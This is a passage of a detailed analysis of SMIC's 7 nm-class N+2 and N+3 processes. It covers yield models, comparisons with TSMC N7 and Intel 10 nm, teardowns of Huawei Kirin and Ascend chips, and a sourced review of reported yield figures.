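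If a die had a 99.9% chance of surviving each added step, 96% of dies would survive 40 steps and 74% would survive 300. A die's chance also depends on its area, so the table below uses the Poisson model to calculate what share of otherwise good dies would survive 300 added steps, given the number of chip-killing defects each step leaves on a wafer.

| Defects from each added step | Added D0 per cm² | 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) |
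|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 30 wafers | 0.014 | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| One per 10 wafers | 0.042 | 94% | 84% | 75% |
| One per 3 wafers | 0.14 | 82% | 57% | 39% |
| One per wafer | 0.42 | 56% | 18% | 6% |

The number of extra steps is a poor guide to yield without some idea of how clean each step is. Even 300 extra steps would ruin fewer than a tenth of the largest dies in a very clean factory, but in a dirtier one they would make a large die almost impossible to manufacture.

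Extra patterning steps also slow process improvement. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi patterning problems grow* notes that they lengthen the time a wafer spends in the factory. A rough industry rule is a day or more per mask, so 25 more masks would add about a month. An engineer who changes a recipe near the start of the process would then wait about a month longer to see the effect on finished dies.

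### Restricted tools, missing parts and fewer wafers

The controls on chipmaking tools cover much more than lithography, and several of them could increase contamination at each step. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on optics. Nobody has published a measurement of how many defects at SMIC come from any one restriction, so the case is mostly inferred from how chip factories work.

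A factory can only correct errors it can detect, so it depends on inspection and measurement tools. The leading maker is KLA, an American company. Suppose a line starts 500 wafers a day and one etching machine begins to shed particles. If a daily inspection catches the fault, at most about 500 wafers are spoiled. If nobody notices until wafer test six weeks later, 21,000 wafers have gone through. Multi-patterning makes these tools more important because errors in early steps grow in later ones. It also makes measurement harder. When Pflüger and colleagues used X-rays to measure deliberate pitch walk at a 32 nm pitch, their uncertainty was between 0.5 and 2 nm, about as large as the errors a factory would want to catch. They also point out that no single method covers everything a factory needs to measure, so a foundry that loses access to one kind of instrument cannot always substitute another.

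Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* relays an account in the South Korean business daily Chosun Biz, from when SMIC was making the Ascend 910B. According to that account, American sanctions had restricted spare parts for SMIC's advanced DUV scanners, SMIC had too few engineers to maintain its machines, and foreign suppliers were reluctant to service them, so breakdowns and defective chips increased. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is modest, because the article gives no breakdown rates and Tom's Hardware doubted the yield figure in the same account. A broken scanner also reduces accuracy, because wafers that should have returned to it have to go to another machine, where ASML's figures suggest that the overlay error could be about twice as large.

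Chinese-made tools may also add defects. Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier have less experience in volume production than Applied Materials or Lam Research, and even a good new machine needs months of adjustment before its results match those of the machine it replaces. The risk should shrink as the tools mature. It is unknown how many defects they add today, because SMIC does not disclose which steps of its advanced processes use them.

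SMIC also has fewer wafers to learn from. According to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020), the company made its billionth good 7 nm die in July 2020, 27 months after volume production began. TSMC says making so many dies helped it see where defects occur. The dies were for well over 100 products from dozens of customers, and this variety helps because each new layout puts some combination of shapes on the wafer that earlier ones did not. TSMC is praising its own scale, but its reasoning is sound. SMIC's advanced lines serve far fewer designs. Ahmad and Wagner report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction. That would spread the wafers over more factories, which helps learning only if the two companies share what they find.

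### TSMC did it without EUV

TSMC began volume production of N7 in April 2018 using only DUV scanners. In *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (2020), Cutress reports that the process reached 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters later, below the 0.13 that Feng and Ma assumed for its early life. At 0.09, the Poisson model gives a yield of 88% for a 137 mm² phone die and 55% for a 665 mm² die. At the defect density of 0.26 implied by Epoch AI's assumption about SMIC, the yield of the larger die falls to 18%.

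A D0 of 0.09 per cm² is 64 chip-killing defects per wafer. If the process has about a thousand steps, each step leaves one such defect for every 16 wafers on average. At a D0 of 0.26, each step would leave one for every five or six wafers. A threefold difference in cleanliness would therefore be enough to produce the whole gap between 55% and 18% yield, even with the same lithography machines and the same number of steps.

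The 0.09 figure comes from TSMC, but Cutress does not say which kind of chip it describes. WikiChip's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* (2019) says that TSMC had begun to report defect densities separately for mobile chips and for high-performance chips of 250 mm² and above. Even at twice the 0.09 density, a 665 mm² die would yield 30%.

TSMC's N7+ process, introduced in 2019, provides a second check because it used EUV for a few critical layers. If DUV multi-patterning had been a major source of defects at 7 nm, replacing some of it should have raised the yield noticeably. TSMC (2019) said only that N7+ yields were similar to those of N7. N7 had already been in production for more than a year, so matching it is some evidence that EUV helped, but N7+ also inherited most of what TSMC had learned on N7.

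EUV's advantage looks clearer at 5 nm, where TSMC used it on many layers. Cutress reports 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² in August 2020, lower than N7 at the same stage of development. He suggests that EUV may be part of the reason, since one EUV step can replace four DUV steps.

TSMC made N7 easier to manufacture by keeping the wiring pitch at 40 nm or above, which double patterning can print, and using SAQP only for the fins, which are regular parallel lines. It had also treated its short-lived 10 nm process largely as practice for N7, according to WikiChip, whereas SMIC went from 14 nm to its 7 nm-class processes without an intermediate generation. N7 therefore shows that an experienced foundry with every tool it wants can get good yields on large dies using DUV and double patterning, but it isn't evidence about a process that relies on SAQP for its wiring.

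### Intel struggled with every tool available

Intel's 10 nm process does provide such evidence. Despite its name, it is comparable to TSMC's 7 nm, and Intel also built it with DUV alone. The lowest wiring layers have pitches of 40 nm and 36 nm, and WikiChip reports that Intel used quadruple patterning for both as well as for the fins. The next four wiring layers needed only double patterning. Semiconductor Digest (2017) had predicted self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) for the fins but thought using it for metal would be "really ambitious".

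Intel planned to ship 10 nm processors in the second half of 2016 but delayed them repeatedly (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*). In July 2015 it postponed volume production to 2017 and blamed multi-patterning. It later moved the date to 2018, and then in April 2018 to 2019, because yields were improving more slowly than expected. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, told analysts that some features needed four, five or even six exposures.

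Intel was then one of the most experienced chipmakers in the world, and no export controls cut it off from tools, parts or vendor engineers, so its delays are good evidence that aggressive DUV patterning is hard for anyone. SAQP may not have been the only cause, since WikiChip lists several other new features in the same process. Intel replaced copper with cobalt in the finest wires and moved the electrical contact for each transistor's gate directly above the transistor's active area, which saves space but leaves less room for error. It was also attempting a 2.7-fold increase in density in one generation. Krzanich admitted that the company "bit off a little too much on this thing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019*, and Intel lowered the target for its next process to a 2.4-fold increase. But he also named lithography as a significant cause of the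 low yields.

Intel did get the process into volume production without EUV, about three years later than planned, and went on to sell a refined version as Intel 7. A foundry can therefore make SAQP work for wiring, given enough time and money.

### What the two cases imply for N+2 and N+3

N+2, the process behind the Ascend 910B and SMIC's share of the 910C, resembles TSMC's N7. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons, its finest wiring has a pitch of roughly 40 to 42 nm, which double patterning can print. TSMC made large dies at those dimensions with the same kind of scanner, so the lack of EUV cannot by itself explain a poor yield on N+2. The more likely causes are dirtier process steps and slower learning. The export controls probably contribute to both, but so would inexperience, and the comparison with TSMC cannot separate the effects of the controls from those of inexperience.

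N+2 is old enough for a rough check on whether SMIC has improved its yield at a normal pace. Phones with N+2 chips went on sale in late 2023. Suppose half of SMIC's 137 mm² phone dies failed then, and the losses fell by 4% a month afterwards, the slow end of what Leachman found in ordinary factories. After three years only 11% or 12% of dies would fail, which matches the 88% yield that TSMC's defect density implies. If the true yield is still near the 70% that Epoch AI assumes, SMIC either started from a much worse position or has learned more slowly than factories normally do. One would expect slow learning from a foundry short of inspection tools and vendor engineers. Neither the 70% nor the 4% was measured at SMIC, so this is only a hint that it has learned slowly.

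N+3, the process used to make the Ascend 950, is closer to Intel's 10 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of 32.5 nm in its lowest wiring layer, which requires SAQP, and found that the next two layers are at the limit of double patterning. They also found that N+3 places the gate contact as Intel did to save space. The lack of EUV is therefore a direct and probably important cause of lower yield for N+3. A denser process would need SAQP on more layers, with more cut masks and tighter overlay on each.

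The lack of EUV and the other restrictions also make each other worse. By the figures in the table, removing 300 steps would lower D0 by only 0.014 in a factory where each step leaves one chip-killing defect per 30 wafers, but by 0.14 in one where each step leaves one per three wafers. If SMIC's steps are dirtier than TSMC's were, EUV would help SMIC more than it helped TSMC at 7 nm.

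## What teardowns show about SMIC's process

SMIC does not publish the dimensions of its advanced processes, so outsiders buy a phone or an AI accelerator, cut up the chip and measure it. Several laboratories have done this with Huawei's phone processors, and their measurements are the best physical evidence about SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. They have learned much less about SMIC from Ascend chips, because the ones they opened contained dies from TSMC.

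### How a teardown works

In Huawei's Mate 80 phones, the memory sits on top of the Kirin 9030 processor, so a laboratory doing a teardown has to remove the memory first. Markings on the memory dies identify the manufacturer. Ahmad and Wagner, who took the Kirin apart for SemiAnalysis, found Samsung memory in one version of the phone, and memory from either Samsung or the Chinese company CXMT in another. The laboratory then photographs the exposed processor die. Cores, caches and graphics units look different, so an analyst can outline each block, measure its area and compare it with the same block on an older chip.

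Individual transistors are too small for an ordinary photograph, so the laboratory cuts a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through and puts it in a transmission electron microscope. It needs cuts in two directions, because a cut across the fins shows the spacing of every second wiring layer and a cut across the gates shows the spacing of the others. Some of the Kirin images cover only a third of a micrometre, so a cut can easily miss its target. One cut aimed at the graphics unit's logic landed in the adjacent memory, which the researchers realised only after analysing the sample's elements with X-rays.

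The measured dimensions also indicate how SMIC made the chip. A single 128 nm starting pattern, divided by four through self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), explains the fins in both the Kirin's processor cores and its memory. The core fins alone could also have come from an unusual starting pattern with two different spacings, but the memory fins follow a longer repeating pattern. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* applies similar reasoning to every layer to reconstruct the full set of masks.

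A teardown cannot measure yield, because the chips come from finished products and have already passed their tests, and because the cross-sections cover almost no area. The widest image that Ahmad and Wagner show is 4.6 µm across. If the slice is 0.1 µm thick and the defect density (D0) is 0.26 per cm², the slice has about a one in 800 million chance of containing a chip-killing defect. Cross-sections can, however, show how many difficult steps a process needs and how much room for error each one leaves.

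### N+3 beside TSMC's N6

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, which TSMC makes on its N6 process. Taiwan's MediaTek designed the Helio for phones costing about $100. N6 and SMIC's N+3 both refine earlier 7 nm-class processes, but TSMC could buy any machine it wanted, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* notes that N6 uses EUV on several layers. The Kirin's die is about 140 mm² and the Helio's only 29 mm², so the useful comparison is between their building blocks.

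Designers build a chip's logic mainly from standard cells, which are small circuits of fixed height placed side by side in rows. The table gives dimensions in nanometres. The N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Fin pitch | not given | 30–32 | 34 |
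| Lowest wiring layer, pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Second wiring layer, pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Third wiring layer, pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Fourth wiring layer, pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| Million transistors per mm² | 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Nobody counted the transistors to get these densities. Ahmad and Wagner used the Bohr metric, which gives a 60% weight to the density of a simple logic gate (a two-input NAND) and 40% to that of a larger storage circuit (a scan flip-flop). The NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide. On N+3 it measures 171 by 228 nm, which works out at 102.6 million transistors per mm². Their total follows if the flip-flop fits 32 transistors into 19 gate pitches, or 129.6 million per mm²:

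0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4

The same two circuits at N6's dimensions give 107.7. Both processes have a gate pitch of 57 nm, so SMIC's 5% lead comes entirely from its cell being 12 nm shorter. An error of 1 nm in the gate pitch would change the result by almost 2%, so it is safer to call the two processes equally dense. The metric also assumes that designers can pack cells tightly everywhere, but the wiring above the cells often prevents this.

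Die photographs provide a check on the cross-sections. From N+2 to N+3, the smaller gate pitch and cell height reduce a cell's area by 18%. The design of Huawei's mid-sized processor core hardly changed between the two generations, but the core shrank by about 22%. Ahmad and Wagner attribute most of this to the process and the rest to a better layout. Memory cells shrank by about 19%, but N+2's had been unusually large, so SMIC was partly catching up. Huawei used the space it saved for an extra mid-sized core, two more graphics units and larger caches, so the die stayed about the same size as the Kirin 9020's.

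### What the density cost SMIC

SMIC matched N6's density without EUV by using several layout techniques at once. Each saves space but leaves the factory less room for error.

N+3 differs most from N6 in the lowest wiring layer, which connects transistors within a cell. N+3 fits five of these wires between the cell's power lines, while N6 and N+2 fit four. Fitting five into a shorter cell required a pitch of 32.5 nm, which needs SAQP, whereas double patterning is enough for N6's 40 nm pitch. The Kirin's wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which is consistent with SAQP, and the gaps between them average about 10 nm.

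The shape of these wires also shows how hard they are to make. A foundry etches a trench, lines it with a barrier that stops copper from leaking into the insulator, and fills the rest with copper. In the Kirin's lowest layer, the trenches narrow towards the bottom visibly more than in the next two layers, and barrier material collects there. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving voids. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this much narrowing to the tight pitch and to trenches that are deep for their width. A narrower wire with more barrier and less copper has higher resistance, which slows signals and wastes power.

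The 32.5 nm pitch attracted attention because it is finer than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use the much newer 18A process. But Intel has less need for such fine wires because it moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, leaving more space for signals on the front. By the Bohr metric, N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A.

In the second wiring layer, SMIC fits three wires for every two gates, while TSMC's N6 has one wire per gate. The extra wires make it easier to route signals through a small cell, but they complicate the layout and patterning. TSMC also used the three-to-two ratio in its 5 nm family and later returned to one wire per gate.

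SMIC also saved space around the transistors. N6 has its gate contacts to one side of the active area, while N+3 has them above it, as in Intel's 10 nm process. Each gate contact in N+3 is therefore very close to the source and drain contacts, and a small overlay error can cause a short circuit. Both foundries separate neighbouring cells with a single isolating gap instead of two, which saves one gate pitch per cell. The narrower gap lets a cell's surroundings affect the electrical behaviour of its transistors. The foundry has to control this effect closely and describe it accurately to designers, or some circuits will be slower than expected.

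The last technique is to use fewer fins. Early fin transistors had three or four fins each, but transistors in N+3 and in N6's dense cells have two. Using fewer fins makes a cell shorter, but the transistor carries less current, and with only two fins, a flaw in one affects half the transistor. Taller fins recover some of the current, and narrower ones give the gate better control over it. N+3's fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for N6, and N+3's have less rounded tops. The published ratios imply widths of roughly 5.4 nm for N+3 and 6.4 nm for N6. At 5.4 nm, a half-nanometre variation changes the width by 9%, and such thin fins are easily damaged during manufacture.

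These measurements come from a few cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that the absolute numbers are approximate. But N+3's fins are consistently closer to the ideal shape than N6's. This is evidence that SMIC can etch very demanding structures, at least on the dies that pass testing, and that its workmanship is not crude throughout.

Designers using N+3 may also have fewer kinds of cell available. TSMC offers a second set of N6 cells with three fins per transistor for the paths that limit a chip's speed. In the Kirin, Ahmad and Wagner found the same two-fin cells in all three types of processor core. They think the reason is SMIC's smaller customer base and the limits of Chinese chip-design software. If no faster cells exist, a designer has to accept a lower clock speed or raise the voltage, which uses more power. But the cut meant to expose the graphics unit's logic missed it, so SMIC may have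 faster cells that the teardown did not find.

### How close N+3 is to 5 nm

TechInsights found that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 on N+3, a scaled version of its 7 nm-class technology (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, December 2025). According to the firm, N+3 is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. Before the teardown, observers disagreed about whether the chip was made on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2.

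Ahmad and Wagner's figures also show that a label such as "5 nm-class" overstates N+3's density. They treat about 138 million transistors per mm² as equal to the density of TSMC's N5, and N+3 reaches 82% of that. TSMC was already making N5 chips in volume in 2020, five years before the Kirin 9030 appeared.

The finest wiring in SMIC's N+2 is similar to that in TSMC's N6, but N+2's gate pitch and cell height are larger. N6 kept the pitches of TSMC's N7, so the common description of N+2 as a close copy of N7, repeated in heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, is a loose one. If SMIC copied N7, it copied the manufacturing approach more closely than the dimensions.

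Huawei's newest phone chip appears to use both SMIC's N+2 and N+3 processes. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open in autumn 2026, revealing two dies bonded face to face. According to Geekerwan's analysis, the die with most of the computing circuits was made on N+3, and the one with the caches and external connections on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. If the analysis is right, Huawei was still using N+3 for its flagship phone a year after the Kirin 9030, and was fitting more transistors into the package by stacking dies instead of moving to a denser process.

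In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepts that SMIC can make a production-quality phone processor on N+3, but concludes that the process will not be viable for much larger data-centre dies, because the limits of DUV and the newness of the process will lead to low yields. This forecast fits the yield models, but it is based on die size and process complexity rather than measured yields. Huawei also put the Ascend 950 into mass production on N+3 at about the time that TechInsights published this view. The Ascend's 400 mm² dies are nearly three times the size of the Kirin's, so N+3 is evidently usable for AI chips of that size. It is harder to tell whether N+3 is economical for them, because Huawei has few alternatives and may accept a yield that a company with access to TSMC would not.

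### Why the Kirin uses more power than Apple's chips

The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 W. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Apple's low-power core draws 1 W and is 20% faster at integer calculations, so it does 5.4 times as much work for the same energy. They attribute the gap to Apple's use of newer TSMC processes and to Huawei's core design, which is several years behind. Huawei's core does about as much work per clock cycle as the Cortex-X2, which Arm introduced in 2021.

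The clock speed each company chooses for its cores probably matters too. A core needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and power rises roughly with the square of the voltage. Huawei's core is designed for speed and Apple's low-power core for efficiency, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of the process.

The fast core in Apple's M1, a 2020 chip that TSMC made on its 5 nm process, is a fairer comparison because it also draws about 4.5 W. It is 57% faster than Huawei's core and does 35% more work per clock cycle, so its clock speed must be about 16% higher (1.35 × 1.16 ≈ 1.57). Work per cycle depends mainly on the core's design, while the clock speed it can reach at a given power depends largely on the process. By this rough split, design accounts for about two-thirds of the gap and the process for one-third.

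The process's true share could be higher. A core that does more work per cycle needs more transistors, and a denser process makes room for them. Those extra transistors use energy every cycle, yet Apple's core still reached a higher clock speed at the same power. But Apple is also very good at designing circuits that save power, which explains some of its clock-speed advantage. The comparison shows that both process and design matter, but not exactly how much each contributes.

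Huawei's own cores are further evidence that design and operating conditions matter. Between the Kirin 9020 and the 9030, its smallest core became 45% more efficient at integer work, while its mid-sized core became 7% less efficient because its power use rose faster than its performance. Both cores had moved from N+2 to N+3, so the process change cannot explain the difference. Neither core could hold its maximum rated clock speed in the tests, which Ahmad and Wagner take as a sign of heat, power or stability limits.

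The published efficiency figures compare Huawei's cores with those of Apple and Arm, so they don't isolate the effect of the process. That would require comparing the power used by the same core design made on both N+3 and N6. N+3's narrow wires and apparent lack of faster cells suggest that it uses more power than N6 at the same density, but how much more is unknown. The 5.4-fold gap is also a poor guide to the Ascend's efficiency, because AI chips use most of their power for matrix arithmetic and moving data.

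### Who made the dies in the Ascend 910C

There is much less evidence about SMIC's large AI dies, because TSMC made the large AI dies that laboratories examined. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (October 2024) reported that TechInsights had opened a Huawei accelerator and found an Ascend 910B die from TSMC, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

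Features such as the shape of the fins and the structure of the wiring can distinguish one foundry's work from another's. A photograph of the die shows Huawei's layout, which is not enough to establish that SMIC made the chip. When Tom's Hardware published photographs of a 910B, it described the chip as "allegedly" made by SMIC.

The dies reached Huawei through an intermediary. According to The Japan Times (2025), the chip in the 910B matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips of that design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the number at 2.9 million and say that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo. Government officials gave CSIS, a Washington think tank,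 the lowest published estimate, more than two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. That figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with the higher estimates.

Teardowns of the 910C gave the same result. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the chip. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) then reported that multiple samples contained TSMC logic dies, along with an older type of HBM and other parts from the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Patel, Nishball and Xie had already written that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies.

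The teardowns show that TSMC dies were common in the 910B and 910C, but not their exact proportion. SMIC may still have made a substantial share of the dies. If it had made half, five chips picked independently would all contain TSMC dies only 3% of the time, but laboratories do not pick chips at random, and several bought together may come from one batch. The teardowns are also not evidence that SMIC was unable to make the same dies.

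Shipment estimates don't show whether SMIC delivered working Ascend dies either. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the other chips in 2025 had one logic die each, the two years' shipments contained between 2.0 and 2.2 million logic dies. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have needed 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered this even if SMIC had delivered no working Ascend dies.

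That is unlikely to be what happened. The same analysts say SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and they expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They thought many of those dies would go unused for lack of HBM. But their production forecast is based on an assumption about SMIC's yield, so it can't be used as evidence for that yield.

If TSMC made the dies in a 910C, the chip's speed and power consumption reflect TSMC's 7 nm process. Testers cannot know whether their results apply to SMIC unless they check who made the dies.

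### The Ascend 950 has yet to get a full teardown

The Ascend 950 should provide much better evidence about SMIC because Huawei cannot use its stock of TSMC dies in it. Epoch AI says SMIC makes the chip's compute dies on N+3. But no laboratory appears to have published cross-sections of the chip, so the N+3 dimensions measured so far all come from phone chips.

The nearest substitute is a set of software tests. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran small programs on a 950PR, the version of the chip that Huawei optimised for processing prompts. In one test, a core reads a memory address that contains the next address to read, so it has to finish each read before starting another. The delay depends on the route between the core and the part of the memory it is reading. The cores fell into two clear groups by their pattern of delays, consistent with two separate dies.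 Other tests showed that the chip had 28 cores for matrix arithmetic and 56 for simpler calculations. These tests can show how a chip is organised, but they can't be used to examine its fins or wires.

A teardown would also settle what kind of memory the 950PR uses. Epoch AI examined a purported image of the package and concluded that the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It thinks Huawei probably used something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. The chip's management software labels the memory "HBM", but that is weak evidence about the hardware.

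Shan and Patel report that the 950 comes in many versions, with different numbers of cores, cache sizes and amounts of memory, though some may exist only for testing or in simulation. They attribute the variety to dies and memory stacks that miss the full specification because they have defects, run too slowly or use too much power. They say Huawei pairs weaker logic dies with weaker memory and sells the result as a lower-grade product. The Atlas 350 card falls short of the 950PR's announced speed and memory, which strengthens the case that Huawei harvests dies. Harvesting does not show that yields are unusually low, since Nvidia also sells chips with some of their cores switched off. The share of dies that qualify for each version would be far more informative, but Huawei does not publish it.

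## Reported yields and SMIC's accounts

Teardowns cannot measure yield, so the published yield figures for SMIC's chips come from people who say they know its results, stock analysts and, in one case, an anonymous social media account. These figures range from about 20% to 70%. SMIC has acknowledged a temporary yield problem in 2025 but has given no percentages. Its accounts combine the results of its advanced processes with those of its large business in older kinds of chip.

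### Leaks, forecasts and a rumour

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* reports that three people connected to Chinese chip designers also told the Financial Times that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes. SMIC's customers know what it charges, but they also have a reason to complain about its prices. That week, engineers told Asia Times that SMIC might achieve yields of 50% at 7 nm and 30% to 40% at 5 nm.

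In mid-2024 Chosun Biz put the yield of the Ascend 910B AI chip at 20%. Tom's Hardware found that translations of the Korean text disagreed on whether four out of five dies were unusable or merely had a defect. In November 2024 Reuters reported a yield of about 20% for the 910C, citing one person briefed on the results, in an article carried by the Taipei Times (2024).

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% about a year earlier. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100* quotes the newspaper, which attributed the figure to two people with knowledge of the matter and defined yield as the percentage of "functional chips" made on Huawei's production line. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that Huawei was aiming for 60% and that the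 Ascend line had made a profit for the first time. They also mention earlier reports of a 50% yield for the 910B.

Two other figures are forecasts by financial firms. Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relies on an excerpt posted online, says Morgan Stanley expected a 30% yield for the 910B at the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027. In April 2025 the South Korean broker Kiwoom Securities expected a yield of about 30% for SMIC's "5 nm" process, compared with over 90% at TSMC, and a price 50% above TSMC's. SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* (2025) reproduces the Chosun Biz article with this forecast. The Financial Times had reported almost exactly the same comparison for 7 nm fourteen months earlier, with a third of TSMC's yield and a 50% higher price, so Kiwoom may have applied an old estimate to a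 new process.

The highest reported yield, 60% to 70% for SMIC's 5 nm process, is a rumour that Fixed Focus Digital, an account on the Chinese social network Weibo, posted in 2025. According to Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, another leaker, @Jukanlosreve, consulted a source in China and called the rumour invented. Neither leaker published evidence. Late in 2025 Bloomberg reported a yield of roughly 20% for Cambricon's largest dies, which SMIC makes on N+2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

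| Published | Chip and process | Yield | Stage or meaning | Source | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | 7 nm class, no chip given | Under a third of TSMC's | Not stated | Unnamed, to the Financial Times | Some sources had ties to chip designers, who want lower prices |
| Feb 2024 | 7 nm and 5 nm, no chip given | 50% and 30–40% | Opinion about what is feasible | Engineers, to Asia Times | Unknown |
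| Mid-2024 | Ascend 910B, N+2 | 20% | Perhaps only dies without defects | Unnamed, to Chosun Biz | Unknown; SMIC competes with South Korea's Samsung |
| Nov 2024 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | About 20% | Not stated | One person briefed on the results, to Reuters | Unknown |
| By Feb 2025 | Ascend 910B | 50% | Not stated | Press reports summarised by Tsai and Li | Unknown |
| Feb 2025 | Ascend 910C, N+2 | Nearly 40%; target 60% | "Functional chips" | Two people, to the Financial Times | Unknown; Huawei benefits from news of progress |
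| Apr 2025 | "5 nm" | About 30% | Forecast | Kiwoom Securities | Sells research to investors |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% at end of 2025; 70% by 2027 | Forecast | Morgan Stanley | Sells research to investors |
| 2025 | "5 nm" | 60–70% | Not stated | Fixed Focus Digital | Gains attention from scoops |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies, N+2 | About 20% | Dies that meet their specification | Unnamed, to Bloomberg | Unknown |

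No measured yield for N+3 or the Ascend 950 seems to have leaked, although the chip has been in mass production since early 2026. The closest figure is a target of at least 50%, which N+3 must reach for the 950 to succeed, according to an analysis copied into *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a defence forum discussion. For a 400 mm² die, a 50% yield requires a defect density (D0) of 0.17 per cm² under the Poisson model. About 78% of Kirin 9030 phone dies would work at that density. TrendForce, writing while Cambricon's next chip was still in testing, considered N+2 the Chinese process with the best stability and yield, which suggests that N+3 was worse on both.

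### What the figures imply about defects

The table below treats each yield as the share of 665 mm² dies with no defects at wafer test. It gives D0 under the Poisson model and the yield the same process would have on a 137 mm² phone die. The last column allows for moderate defect clustering (α = 2 in the negative binomial model).

| Yield of 665 mm² die | D0 per cm² (Poisson) | Phone die yield (Poisson) | Phone die yield (clustered) |
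|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 72% | 64% |
| 30% | 0.18 | 78% | 73% |
| 40% | 0.14 | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 87% | 85% |
| 60% | 0.08 | 90% | 89% |

The leaked reports of a 20% yield fit well with the 70% yield that Epoch AI assumes for the Kirin 9020, but nobody has leaked a yield for a Kirin chip to check that assumption against.

The claim that SMIC's yield is less than a third of TSMC's also fits if it refers to large dies. At the 0.09 defects per cm² that TSMC reached on its 7 nm process, a 665 mm² die yields 55%, and a third of that is 18%. If the claim refers to phone chips, it contradicts the Ascend reports, because almost no Ascend die would work at the defect density it implies. A phone die would yield 88% at TSMC and therefore at most 29% at SMIC, which implies at least 0.9 defects per cm².

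By the same reasoning, a 60% to 70% "5 nm" yield on a 140 mm² phone die implies that 23% to 36% of 400 mm² dies would work. The rumour and Kiwoom's 30% could therefore both be roughly right if the rumour was about a phone chip and the forecast about an AI chip. If Kiwoom's 30% was for a phone chip, only about 3% of the Ascend 950's dies would be free of defects. Without harvesting, Huawei would then need nearly 50,000 wafers a month to make the roughly one million 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Morgan Stanley thinks SMIC will process at most 18,000 wafers a month for AI chips even in 2027.

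The 910C's reported yields can also be checked against how quickly factories usually improve. A rise from 20% to 40% is equivalent to losses on a phone die falling from 28% to 17%. If that took a year, losses fell by about 4% a month, which is at the slow end of the range Leachman found in ordinary factories. But Reuters reported 20% only three months before the Financial Times reported 40%. If both figures were current when published, losses fell by about 15% a month, which is much faster than usual. Reuters' source may have had old results, or the two figures may measure different things.

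### How one process could have several reported yields

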